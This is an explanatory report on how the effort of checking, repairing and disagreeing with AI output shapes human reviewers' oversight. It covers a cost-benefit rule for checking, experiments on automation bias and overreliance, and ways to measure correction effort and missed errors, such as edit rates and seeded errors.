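# How the cost of correcting AI output affects human oversight

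## What correcting an AI system involves and what it costs

Human oversight of an AI system usually means that a person looks at what the system produces and can accept, change or reject it. Translators do this with machine-translated sentences, programmers with suggested code, doctors with alerts and drafted notes, and civil servants with recommendations about cases. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, may ask its user for permission before it deletes a file. This report calls all of these people reviewers. Organisations count on reviewers to catch the system's mistakes. Whether they do depends partly on skill and attention, and partly on how much work it takes to correct a mistake compared with letting it through.

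In an experiment on how people handle AI suggestions, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), correcting a figure took more work than accepting it. Reviewers saw a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company's report, and above it the line "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 means indirect emissions along the company's value chain, such as business travel.) Below were two options, "Correct" and "Incorrect, Enter correct value", the second followed by an empty box. Accepting the figure took one click, whether or not the reviewer had looked at the table. A reviewer who thought the figure was wrong had to find the right one, check that it belonged to the right year and scope, and type it in.

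### The steps of a correction

The number 533 does appear in the Scope 3 row of that table, under 2020. Suppose the AI had instead given 869, the 2019 figure one column to the left.

The reviewer has to notice that something may be off, but nothing about 869 suggests an error, since it is a plausible number and does appear in the table. Google's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of its guidebook for designers of AI products, uses the term "background errors" for mistakes that neither the user nor the system detects. Because users cannot report errors they have not seen, Google advises product teams to look for them through a separate quality assurance process.

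The reviewer then checks the output against the table, the original sentence or the patient's record. For 869, this means reading across one row, which takes seconds. It takes longer if the number breaks a rule about what counts. Rules at the foot of the same screen require a value to cover the whole company and to be an absolute amount in tonnes, so a reviewer may have to read footnotes to find out whether a legible figure leaves out the foreign factories. The checking cost is the time and mental effort needed to find out whether an output is wrong. Reviewers spend this time and effort before they know whether there is an error, and with a reasonably good system there usually isn't one.

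Some AI output would take a person too much effort to check, such as ten thousand lines of code delivered overnight or an argument in a field the reviewer does not know. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to keep human supervision effective when AI output is too much or too hard for people to check unaided.

The reviewer then decides whether to correct the output. Sometimes the check settles this, but it often leaves doubt, and the reviewer has to make a rough judgment about whether the harm an error would do justifies the effort of changing the output.

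A reviewer who decides to act can repair the output or report it. The repair cost is the time and effort needed to replace a wrong output with a right one once the error is known. In the emissions case it is tiny, since anyone who has found out that 869 belongs to 2019 has already seen 533 in the next column. In other work, an error can be easy to detect but hard to repair. A programmer may see a test fail within a second but need a day to find the fix, and a reader can be sure that a translated sentence is clumsy without having a better one ready. Reporting an error, by flagging it or sending a note to a colleague, leaves the repair to someone else.

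Finally, the reviewer has to confirm that the repair took effect, because the new value may not have been saved, or the system may produce the same wrong output again from the same data. Making a correction last is part of the work of repair, but people tend to forget this step when they estimate how long a correction takes.

### The cost of disagreeing

The cost of disagreeing is the extra burden that rules and other people can place on someone who corrects an AI system, apart from the work of finding and fixing the error. That person may have to give a written reason, get a second signature, or have an awkward conversation with a manager, and may be blamed if the correction turns out to be mistaken.

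The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend immigration actions to caseworkers. IPIC runs on fixed business rules, with no machine learning, but the caseworkers are in the same position as any reviewer of AI output. The campaign group Privacy International (2025) described the procedure in a complaint to the data protection regulator, using training materials that the Home Office had released under freedom of information law. Caseworkers accept or reject each recommendation, and in some versions can put it on hold. They must enter an explanation for a rejection but not for an acceptance. After a rejection, they must also make sure that the case does not come back into the tool for the same recommendation. Privacy International's article *Automating the hostile environment* adds that a rejection stays open to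 change for longer than an acceptance does. The group worries that officials with heavy targets and backlogs will rubber-stamp recommendations because that is less work.

The Home Office disputes this picture. It told the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, that a member of staff considers every recommendation and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, as the ICO recorded in its decision on one of the information requests. Privacy International quotes the Home Office as saying that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and that an acceptance has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. That last step is a safeguard if the person entering the action looks at the case again. The absence of targets is less reassuring, because a caseworker with a long queue may prefer the option without a text box even when there is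 no target to meet. We cannot tell from the form's design how often caseworkers act on that preference.

Asking caseworkers for a written reason when they reject a recommendation helps whoever audits the decision, may help the people who maintain the tool, and probably stops some careless rejections. But if only rejections require a reason, auditors have no reasoning to review when a caseworker wrongly accepts a recommendation.

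### Why accepting is cheaper and formal power goes unused

Accepting an AI system's output nearly always takes less effort than correcting it, mostly for reasons that have little to do with any one interface. The system has already supplied an answer, so a reviewer who accepts it can leave it as it is, while one who corrects it has to find or make a replacement. Accepting can take one click whether the output is a number or forty pages, but correcting takes longer the more there is to fix.

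An honest acceptance takes as much checking as a correction, but a reviewer can also accept without checking, and the record will look the same. Corrections are harder to fake, since a replacement value typed in at random is likely to be wrong and has the reviewer's name on it. Correcting also often exposes the reviewer to more blame. If an accepted output proves wrong, the reviewer shares the fault with the system and whoever bought it, but a wrong correction is the reviewer's fault alone. The main exception is output that people can dismiss with one click and no follow-up, as with many pop-up alerts, where disagreeing is the easier option.

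People quickly learn which answers take more work. Survey respondents are well known to adapt once they discover which answers bring follow-up questions, and Beck and colleagues expect people who review AI suggestions to do the same when one answer requires extra work.

A person may have full formal power to overrule a system but rarely use it. Sometimes they lack that power in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a report on human oversight in September 2025. EDPS (2025) lists wrong assumptions about oversight, including that human operators have the authority to decide and that they have proper mechanisms to override the system. *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a digest of that report by the law firm Fox Rothschild, includes the advice that operators should be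 able to act independently "without fear of repercussions", which would make disagreeing less risky for them. In other cases, operators have both the authority and the mechanism, but each correction seems slightly more trouble than it is worth, for example late in the day with many items left to review.

In interface design, a correction affordance is any means an interface gives a person to flag, edit, reject, interrupt or undo what an AI system does. Examples include the empty box on the emissions screen, an undo command and a stop button. If the policy allows staff to override the system but the screen has no affordance for it, they have to phone or email the IT department, and few people will do that.

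### Undercorrection, overcorrection and automation bias

Reviewers can fail in two directions. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, because some decision-makers accept its suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle. Beck and colleagues measure both failures as rates:

$$\text{undercorrection} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}} \qquad \text{overcorrection} = \frac{\text{right outputs changed or rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

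Undercorrection and overcorrection rates have different denominators, and forgetting this easily leads to mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 figures are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 30 of the wrong ones and needlessly changes 19 of the 950 right ones. The undercorrection rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the overcorrection rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. The reviewer handled 95.1% of all the figures properly, but a reviewer who marked every figure "Correct" without reading any would have scored 95%.

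Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It is one cause of undercorrection, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A caseworker who knows a recommendation is wrong, but accepts it because rejecting it means writing a paragraph, adds to undercorrection without showing automation bias. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. That awareness may well help someone who trusts the machine too much, but it does not reduce the work of rejecting a recommendation.

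### Friction on correcting and friction on accepting

Designers call anything that makes an action slower or more laborious "friction". The empty box and the compulsory explanation add friction to correcting. A review process could add friction to accepting by, for example, requiring the reviewer to open the source table before the "Correct" button works, or to click on the cell the figure came from. It should reduce friction on correcting, so that a reviewer who has found an error is more likely to act on it. It should also increase friction on accepting, so that it is harder to approve an output without reading it.

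Many organisations end up slowing corrections rather than acceptances, perhaps because this adds less time overall. With the same 1,000 figures and 50 errors, ten extra seconds on every acceptance would add more than two and a half hours, nearly all of it spent on figures that were right. An extra minute on every correction would add 50 minutes if the reviewer caught every error, and less if they missed some. But that minute would almost always delay the reviewer in fixing a real error, which is the job the organisation put them there to do.

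Both rules have limits. If changing outputs is too easy, reviewers may change ones that were right, and if accepting them is too slow, the review may take more time than the system saves. How slow accepting should be also depends on how much harm a missed error would do. In a May checklist, EDPS (2026) recommends oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and robust procedures where people's rights are at stake and lighter ones where they are not.

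### What published design guidelines already ask for

The idea that correction should be easy has been around for years. Microsoft, Google and Apple all published guidelines for AI products in May and June 2019. In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) divided the three sets into 194 statements and found that all three companies dealt with errors at length, in 26 statements altogether.

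Two of Microsoft's 18 guidelines, as listed in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025), are to make it easy to dismiss or ignore what the AI offers, and to make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the AI is wrong. For the second, Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* provides patterns that designers can copy, which let users change a classification, make detailed edits, undo an automated action, or edit many items at once. Another pattern, in Microsoft's *Do G9 through G15*, is to make clear to users that their corrections will serve as feedback for the system.

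Apple's *Corrections* gives the most detailed advice. When an app crops a photo badly, people should be able to fix it with controls they already know, see the result at once, and not have to make the same correction again. Where possible, Apple prefers letting people pick from a few suggested alternatives (guided corrections) to making them supply the answer themselves (freeform corrections). By that standard, the empty box on the emissions screen is the design that takes more effort to correct. Apple tells designers never to rely on corrections to make up for poor results, and warns that people will probably stop using a feature if doing the task themselves seems easier.

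The companies' advice is good, but they wrote it with consumers in mind. Someone whose holiday photo is missing a head notices the error immediately, cares about it, benefits from fixing it and can switch the feature off. A reviewer with a thousand emissions figures has none of these advantages, and a caseworker cannot stop using the ministry's tool. Most of the guidelines therefore make errors easier to fix. They do less to make output easier to check, although Google does tell designers that users who take over from a failed system need to know what the situation is, what to do next and how to do it. Product designers have largely no control over the consequences of disagreeing with the system, since employers set them.

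One piece of Apple's advice in Zhao and Xu's list would do harm in a review queue. Apple suggests putting the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it in advance, so that people need not read the others. This helps someone choosing a song, but for someone checking a diagnosis it makes accepting the AI's answer easier, when the design should make correcting it easier.

The guidelines are also not evidence that easier correction leads people to catch more errors. Wright and colleagues called many of them "clearly aspirational" and wanted someone to study how far companies follow them. For people who design or evaluate review processes, it is still unclear how much the difference in effort between correcting an output and accepting it affects the number of errors that people catch and fix. It is also unclear which changes to the process would narrow that difference without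 wasting reviewers' time.

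## Predicting when a reviewer will check and correct

A sensible reviewer with a long queue will check an AI system's output if the check seems worth the time. A short formula for this idea helps show which demands on the reviewer matter most in a given review process. It also leads to some predictions that are not obvious, such as that people will look for errors less if errors become harder to repair.

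### A rule for when checking pays

Picture a reviewer with one output on the screen, who can accept it unread or check it first. Five quantities bear on the choice, and the last three are in minutes of the reviewer's time:

- $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong.
- $d$ is the chance that a check reveals the error, if there is one.
- $c$ is the checking cost.
- $k$ is the repair cost.
- $B$ is what a fixed error is worth to the reviewer, meaning the most time they would give up to have it fixed. It may include rework they would otherwise face later, blame they would otherwise get, or pride in the work.

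It is easiest to start with the reviewer's last decision, which is whether to repair an error that the check has revealed. The reviewer cannot get the checking time back, so it doesn't affect this decision. If $B$ is larger than $k$, the reviewer makes the repair and gains $B-k$.

Before the check, the reviewer does not know whether there is anything to find. The check leads to a repair only if the output is wrong and the check reveals it, which happens with probability $p \cdot d$. The checking cost comes every time. So checking pays if

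$$p \cdot d \cdot (B-k) > c$$

Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time, a check reveals 80% of errors, and fixing an error is worth 30 minutes of the reviewer's time but takes 5. The average gain from a check is then 0.05 × 0.8 × (30 − 5), or 1.0 minutes. If a check takes 0.9 minutes, the gain is slightly larger, so the reviewer checks. The gain falls to 0.8 minutes, and checking is no longer worthwhile, if either repairs take 10 minutes instead of 5 or the error rate drops from 5% to 4%.

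Rearranging the formula gives the error rate at which the reviewer stops checking:

$$p^{*} = \frac{c}{d\,(B-k)} = \frac{0.9}{0.8 \times 25} = 0.045$$

With these costs, a reviewer checks a system's output if the system errs more than 4.5% of the time, and otherwise accepts it unread.

Few reviewers actually calculate this. The claim is only that their habits drift towards roughly the choices this formula gives. The formula also assumes that reviewers either do a check or skip it, and that a check never makes a correct output look wrong.

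### Costly repairs stop people looking

When a repair takes 10 minutes, a fixed error is still worth 30 minutes to the reviewer, who would correct any error they found. But they find none, because they have stopped checking. An organisation that studies its own records could easily be misled, because the records would show that reviewers repair nearly every error they find, so repair would not look like the problem.

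Making it harder to disagree has the same effect, since it adds to $k$. If a caseworker needs five minutes to write the reason for a rejection, a five-minute repair takes ten minutes, which in the example is enough to end checking altogether.

Slightly faster checks can make up for longer repairs. A reviewer who checks spends time on every output but makes a repair only when a check finds an error, which in the example happens once in 25 checks. An extra minute per repair therefore discourages checking only as much as an extra 2.4 seconds per check. With ten-minute repairs, the reviewer would start checking again if each check became a little over six seconds faster.

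### Better systems can get less scrutiny

Suppose the system in the example produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 5%. The reviewer checks them all, catches 40 of the 50 errors and misses 10. A new version lowers the error rate to 4%, but the reviewer stops checking, so all 40 errors get through. The error rate has fallen by a fifth, but the final work contains four times as many errors.

This jump depends on people checking either fully or not at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, modeled a worker who chooses how long to check, with each extra minute finding less than the one before. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it gets through. Checking then takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. Above that rate, a worker who knows the error rate checks a better system for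 less time, and wrong outputs get through at the same 0.85%. Lijo concludes that a better model makes the work "faster, not cleaner", but the work does not get worse.

So it matters whether people cut back on checking gradually or suddenly. Lijo tested this only on an AI model reviewing another model's drafts, which is no direct evidence about people. The reviewing model checked all the figures or none, and switched near the point where the costs in its instructions broke even. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also predicts sudden switches, using a mathematical model of workers who choose whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. In that model, a very slight difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to check and the other to hand over the work and accept what comes back.

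The best evidence on people comes from a field experiment on hiring. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations, and randomly varied the quality of those recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's trial summary. Those with the worse AI put in more effort and spent more time on each résumé. The rule predicts that effort drops when $p$ falls, and here the drop outweighed the gain in AI quality. But if a system becomes good enough, results will improve even if people stop checking.

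### The reviewer's loss and everyone else's

$B$ is the value of a fixed error to the reviewer, which may be far less than the harm the error does to other people. In the first example, the reviewer values a fixed error at 30 minutes. Suppose that colleagues and customers lose 600 minutes when an error is missed. Checking is then worthwhile for the organisation as long as the system's error rate is above about 0.2%, but the reviewer stops checking once the rate falls below 4.5%. Between these two rates, a reviewer acting sensibly in their own interest will accept outputs unread that the organisation would want someone to check.

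Huang and colleagues model this gap by giving the worker and the institution separate stakes in the result. They find that having AI makes some workers less valuable to the institution, even though those workers act rationally and have no bias towards the machine. The workers at risk are those who are poor at detecting errors. They have to work harder to find each error, so it is reasonable for them to check less. Training them to resist automation bias would not help, because checking takes more effort than it is worth to them.

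### Five experiments with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Earlier studies had mostly found that people accept wrong AI answers just as often when the AI explains itself, and some researchers attributed this to cognitive bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those studies had taken about as much work as doing the task.

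They ran five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured the undercorrection rate, which is how often participants accepted a wrong answer.

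Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the size of the maze in their first experiment. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10), as expected if people check less when checking takes more effort. Highlighted paths made no difference in the easy mazes, where people could see the answer themselves, but reduced undercorrection in the hard mazes (50 by 50), where following a line is far quicker than searching. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one.

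The researchers then changed the explanation. A written path ("left, up, right, up...") contains the same information as a highlighted one but takes much more work to follow. People accepted more wrong answers with written paths than with highlighted ones, and about as many as with no explanation at all. When the researchers made errors easy to see by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate is probably not exactly zero.

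The fourth experiment varied $B$ by paying each participant a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer on some hard mazes and $0.50 on others. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was high, although bonus pay does not always have this effect. In the last experiment, participants could earn 100 credits using only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits if they also got an explanation. They gave up more credits for explanations in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for explanations that highlighted the path than for written ones. The explanations they valued most were generally the ones that had reduced undercorrection.

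These results are good evidence that people respond to $c$ and $B$. They don't show whether costly repairs make people check less, because none of the experiments varied the repair cost. A participant who saw the path go through a wall could avoid undercorrection by clicking any other exit, right or wrong. The stakes were also low, some participants enjoyed the puzzles, and the explanations always exposed the error to anyone who followed them, which real explanations rarely do.

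### Explanations help when they make checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation of AI advice helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. The explanation need not show how the system actually reached its answer, and one that does may be useless to a reviewer.

Fok and Weld compare two cases in which the AI highlights text. In the first, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, and a person can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, the AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It wrongly answers yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review goes on to call the film terrible, but a person has to read all of it to find that out. They call this kind of error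 "plausible but wrong". In terms of the rule, the highlighting cuts the checking cost for the question about Einstein but not for the film review, where it may also lower $d$ if people read only the highlighted words.

Fok and Weld also discuss cases where the AI is right but its explanation is wrong. A reviewer may then overcorrect by rejecting the right answer. A reviewer who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time.

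To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and note whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In five cases the explanation made the answer checkable, and the team did better in all five. In the other 24, the team did better in only three, and in those three it had also done better when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. The maze experiments, which are among the five, are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the explanation and kept the task the same.

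Reviewers who ask for explanations may get ones that don't help them. For example, a caseworker who is given a list of the factors that influenced a risk score can seldom tell from it whether the score is right.

### What reviewers believe about the error rate

The rule uses the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. Lijo calculated how much time misplaced trust wastes when errors take five minutes to find on average. A worker who thinks the system errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but the total loss is 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Thinking that it errs ten times more often than it does wastes only about 7 minutes, so when in doubt it is better to trust the system too little.

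When Lijo told the AI reviewer that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

People have to learn the error rate from the errors they see, and they seem to adjust too little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Someone who expected the same failure rate to continue would value that chance at $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Participants may have expected their own instructions to work less well than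 those in the demonstration. That would explain why bids were low overall, but the small differences between them are harder to explain. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool rather than to check it, so it is only indirect evidence about the rule.

A reviewer who checks only occasionally has even less to learn from, because errors they miss look like correct outputs. Error rates also affect $d$, since people tend to miss rare targets even when looking for them.

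Experts can also give AI predictions too little weight, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen for themselves, and on average they did no better with the AI than without it. So we cannot use the rule to predict whether a given group of reviewers will trust a system too much or too little.

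### Wrong scores that were easy to correct

According to the rule, reviewers should catch nearly every error if checking and repair take almost no effort. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested a situation close to this. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. A list showed whether each of the five answers was correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, for a fair score of 8, and others saw only one, for a fair score of 2. The researchers randomly attributed the score of 5 to either a human colleague or an AI grader. Teachers only had to count the correct answers to check the score and enter a different number to repair it.

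Many teachers did not fully correct the score. When it was three points too low and supposedly came from a colleague, their own grades were still 1.4 points away from the fair score on average, though some of that gap may be honest disagreement about what the work deserved. When the same score supposedly came from an AI, the gap was 1.6 points. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the score was three points too high, the label made no significant difference, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size. A combined analysis of both groups did find that the label mattered more when the score was too low.

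Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left the harsh scores uncorrected because a strict AI seemed competent. This explanation is weakly supported, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague even when the score was harsh.

A defender of the rule could say that the teachers had little reason to care, since the pupil was fictional and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey. The teachers may also have assumed that an AI would be good at adding up marks, which would lower the $p$ they had in mind. Both points are reasonable, but the rule is hard to prove wrong because nobody can observe $p$ and $B$ directly, and suitable guesses about them can make it fit almost any behaviour after the fact. The rule is more useful for predicting which way behaviour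 will move when a designer changes one cost and leaves the rest alone.

### Overrides that needed a supervisor

People sometimes correct a system even though the process makes it hard. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 using official records. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

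A technical fault then caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong data, often by treating a family's records as empty. Neither the county nor the workers knew this at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

When the tool marked a case as mandatory to investigate, workers sent it for investigation 66% of the time. They sent 57% of the cases that the tool had marked by mistake and obtained approval to close the other 43%. They also noticed when scores were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that they were right to do so, since more than half of the underrated cases they sent led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others they sent from that range.

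These results are consistent with the rule. The workers had to listen to the call anyway and could look up the original records, so checking the score took little extra effort, and a wrong decision could leave a child in danger. When $c$ is low and $B$ is high, the rule predicts that people will tolerate a fairly high cost of disagreeing. But the approval step may have prevented some corrections. Workers followed more than half of the mistaken markings, and because every marked case needed approval to close, we can't tell how many more they would have closed without that requirement. Many of the scores were also only slightly off, which made the errors harder to notice.

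De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The workers could read the raw records and form their own view, and the tool gave them only a score, with no summary of the underlying data that might have tempted them to skip the records. The researchers leave open whether staff who had always worked with the tool would have overridden it as often.

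## Measuring correction effort and missed errors

An organisation cannot see how much its reviewers value fixing an error, but it can measure how much effort they spend and how many errors they miss. It needs both measurements, because judging reviewers on time alone can favour those who miss errors. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted page of company figures. One checks it against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, leaves both errors in and finishes in six minutes.

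### Time, typing and thinking

Most ways of measuring effort come from research on post-editing, which is correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. In 2001 the translation researcher Hans Krings divided post-editing effort into three kinds: temporal, technical and cognitive. In *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* (2017), Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues recorded all three while 13 professional translators and 10 students corrected machine translations of English newspaper articles.

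Temporal effort is the time a person takes to turn the machine's output into a good text. It is the easiest kind to record, since software can log when someone opens and saves an item. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text, which a keystroke logger records. Cognitive effort is the thinking the task requires. No instrument records it directly, so researchers infer it from pauses in typing and from eye movements. The pause ratio, for example, is the time spent in pauses divided by the total editing time. An eye tracker counts and times fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

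Pauses and eye fixations are rough signs of thinking. Daems and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people's eyes stopped more often on bad machine translations than on good ones, but not for longer each time. Another study found no conclusive link between the pause ratio and features of the source text that cause problems for machine translation. In Daems and colleagues' own experiment, different kinds of translation error affected different measures of effort, so recording only one measure will miss some of the effort.

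Few organisations will use eye trackers, and time stamps are enough for most purposes. The software can log when a reviewer opens an output, makes the first edit and saves. Reviewers spend most of the time before the first edit checking, and most of the time after it making repairs. Time spent filling in a compulsory "reason" box is part of the effort of disagreeing. The split is imprecise because people keep checking while they edit. Logs also don't show how much a reviewer dreads an argument with a manager, so someone has to ask.

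To compare two designs, an organisation should give the same outputs to different reviewers, because checking a sentence once affects how a person checks it again. Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is Effort*, used this method to measure how much time grammar-correction software saves. Professional editors corrected 5,789 sentences in three versions, with a different editor for each version: the original and the output of each of two grammar tools. Editors spent 31 seconds on average on an original sentence and about 27 on a tool's output, a saving of roughly four seconds.

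Vadehra and colleagues discarded the 2% of corrections that took longer than 250 seconds. Some cut-off is necessary because people leave their desks with a sentence open. But it may also remove corrections that really were slow, which matter most for studying how much effort correction takes.

### Edit rates

Researchers often count edits instead of timing people, because the count requires only the machine's text and a corrected one. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined the translation edit rate (TER) of a machine translation by comparing it with a reference, a translation known to be good:

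$$\text{TER} = \frac{\text{smallest number of edits that turns the output into the reference}}{\text{number of words in the reference}}$$

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a sequence of consecutive words to another place. Each edit counts as one, no matter how far the words move. If there are several references, the score is the number of edits needed to match the closest one, divided by the average length of the references.

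TER often overstates errors, since two correct translations of the same sentence may share few words. Snover and colleagues therefore introduced a human-targeted version, HTER. A person edits the machine's output as little as possible until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the edited text becomes the reference for counting edits. In a test on 100 Arabic sentences, the average rate was 49.6% with ordinary references and 33.5% with targeted ones, because much of what had looked like error was only a different choice of words.

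Suppose a system translates a line from a medicine leaflet as "The patient should take one tablet every evening with food and afterwards drink at least one full glass of the water." A translator replaces "evening" with "morning", moves "afterwards" to the end and deletes the "the" before "water". The corrected sentence has 20 words, leaving out the full stop, so the human-targeted edit rate is

$$\frac{3}{20} = 0.15$$

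### What an edit count leaves out

The three edits to the leaflet count equally, but they differ in difficulty and importance. Anyone fluent in English can see that "the water" is odd, but "evening" looks correct, so the translator has to read the original to find the error. If the original is smudged and the translator spends ten minutes looking for the dosing instructions elsewhere, correcting "evening" still counts as one edit and adds only 0.05 to the rate. The count also leaves out work that doesn't show in the final text. Daems and colleagues point out that a post-editor may change the same phrase several times before settling on a version.

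Vadehra and colleagues tested how well edits predict the time editors spend on a sentence. Their models used the number and type of edits, the sentence's length and whether it needed correction. The best models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.56 with the actual times, explaining roughly a third of the variation. They were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, for sentences that took about half a minute. Rewriting a phrase had the largest effect on time, far more than fixing a spelling mistake. Vadehra and colleagues also concluded that editors spent a good part of their time deciding whether a sentence was wrong, which an edit count does not measure.

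An edit count of zero is the hardest to interpret. The output may be perfect, the reviewer may have read it and missed an error, or nobody may have read it. In *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, Picinini and Ueffing studied missed errors at eBay, using 713 passages of product descriptions that a translator had post-edited from English into Portuguese. A second expert then prepared a carefully corrected version, which showed that the translator had left in about 18 machine errors per 1,000 words. The edit rate between the machine's text and the translator's was a weak sign of these errors, averaging 0.21 in passages where the translator had left one in and 0.26 in the others.

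Picinini and Ueffing also looked for unread text by averaging the edit rate over 30 passages at a time. The average dipped in two places, and when they read those passages, they found that the translator had skipped work in only one place. A dip in the edit rate is therefore a good reason to inspect the work, but it doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

### Acceptance rates and agreement between reviewers

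Many organisations already record how often reviewers accept an AI system's output. The acceptance rate has the same weakness as an edit count of zero, and it can also mislead about people who do read the output. In the talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Lee (2026), a software engineer at the language-learning company Duolingo, describes users who accept a suggestion and then rewrite or delete it. A log that ends when the user clicks "accept" counts this as a success. Lee advises recording the difference between what the system proposed and what the person kept.

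A second reviewer's agreement adds little evidence if both reviewers saw the AI's suggestion, because two people who accept everything will always agree while missing every error. Even careful reviewers tend to favour the text they are shown. In a study by Snover and colleagues, editors corrected machine translations, and other editors then checked the results without seeing the machine's output. The second group changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small slips such as wrong verb forms. These changes raised the measured edit rate because the first editors had tended to err in the machine's favour.

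Low agreement between reviewers is not a sign of carelessness. Vadehra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three people judged whether each of 200 sentences was correct. Agreement between the three pairs of judges was 0.40, 0.23 and 0.16, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. A second opinion is useful, but the person giving it should form it before seeing the AI's answer.

### Planting errors on purpose

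The most direct way to find out how many errors reviewers miss is to plant known errors, called seeded errors, in the work. The organiser knows where each error is and what the right answer would be, so the count doesn't depend on reviewers agreeing with each other. Researchers have hidden errors in machine translations (13 in one experiment) and in AI-drafted messages for physicians to check.

The organiser starts by listing the kinds of error the system makes, from trivial to serious, and plants some of each. Reviewers can be good at finding one kind and poor at finding another. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had falsified some of the ratings. They detected 29% of the false ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Missing information is also easy to overlook. Litvak (2026),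 in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a design that would also work with human reviewers. The researchers made four copies of each scientific paper. They left one clean to count false objections and put four errors in each of the other three: one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one in the citations. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. Spreading the 12 errors over three copies kept any single copy from looking suspiciously bad.

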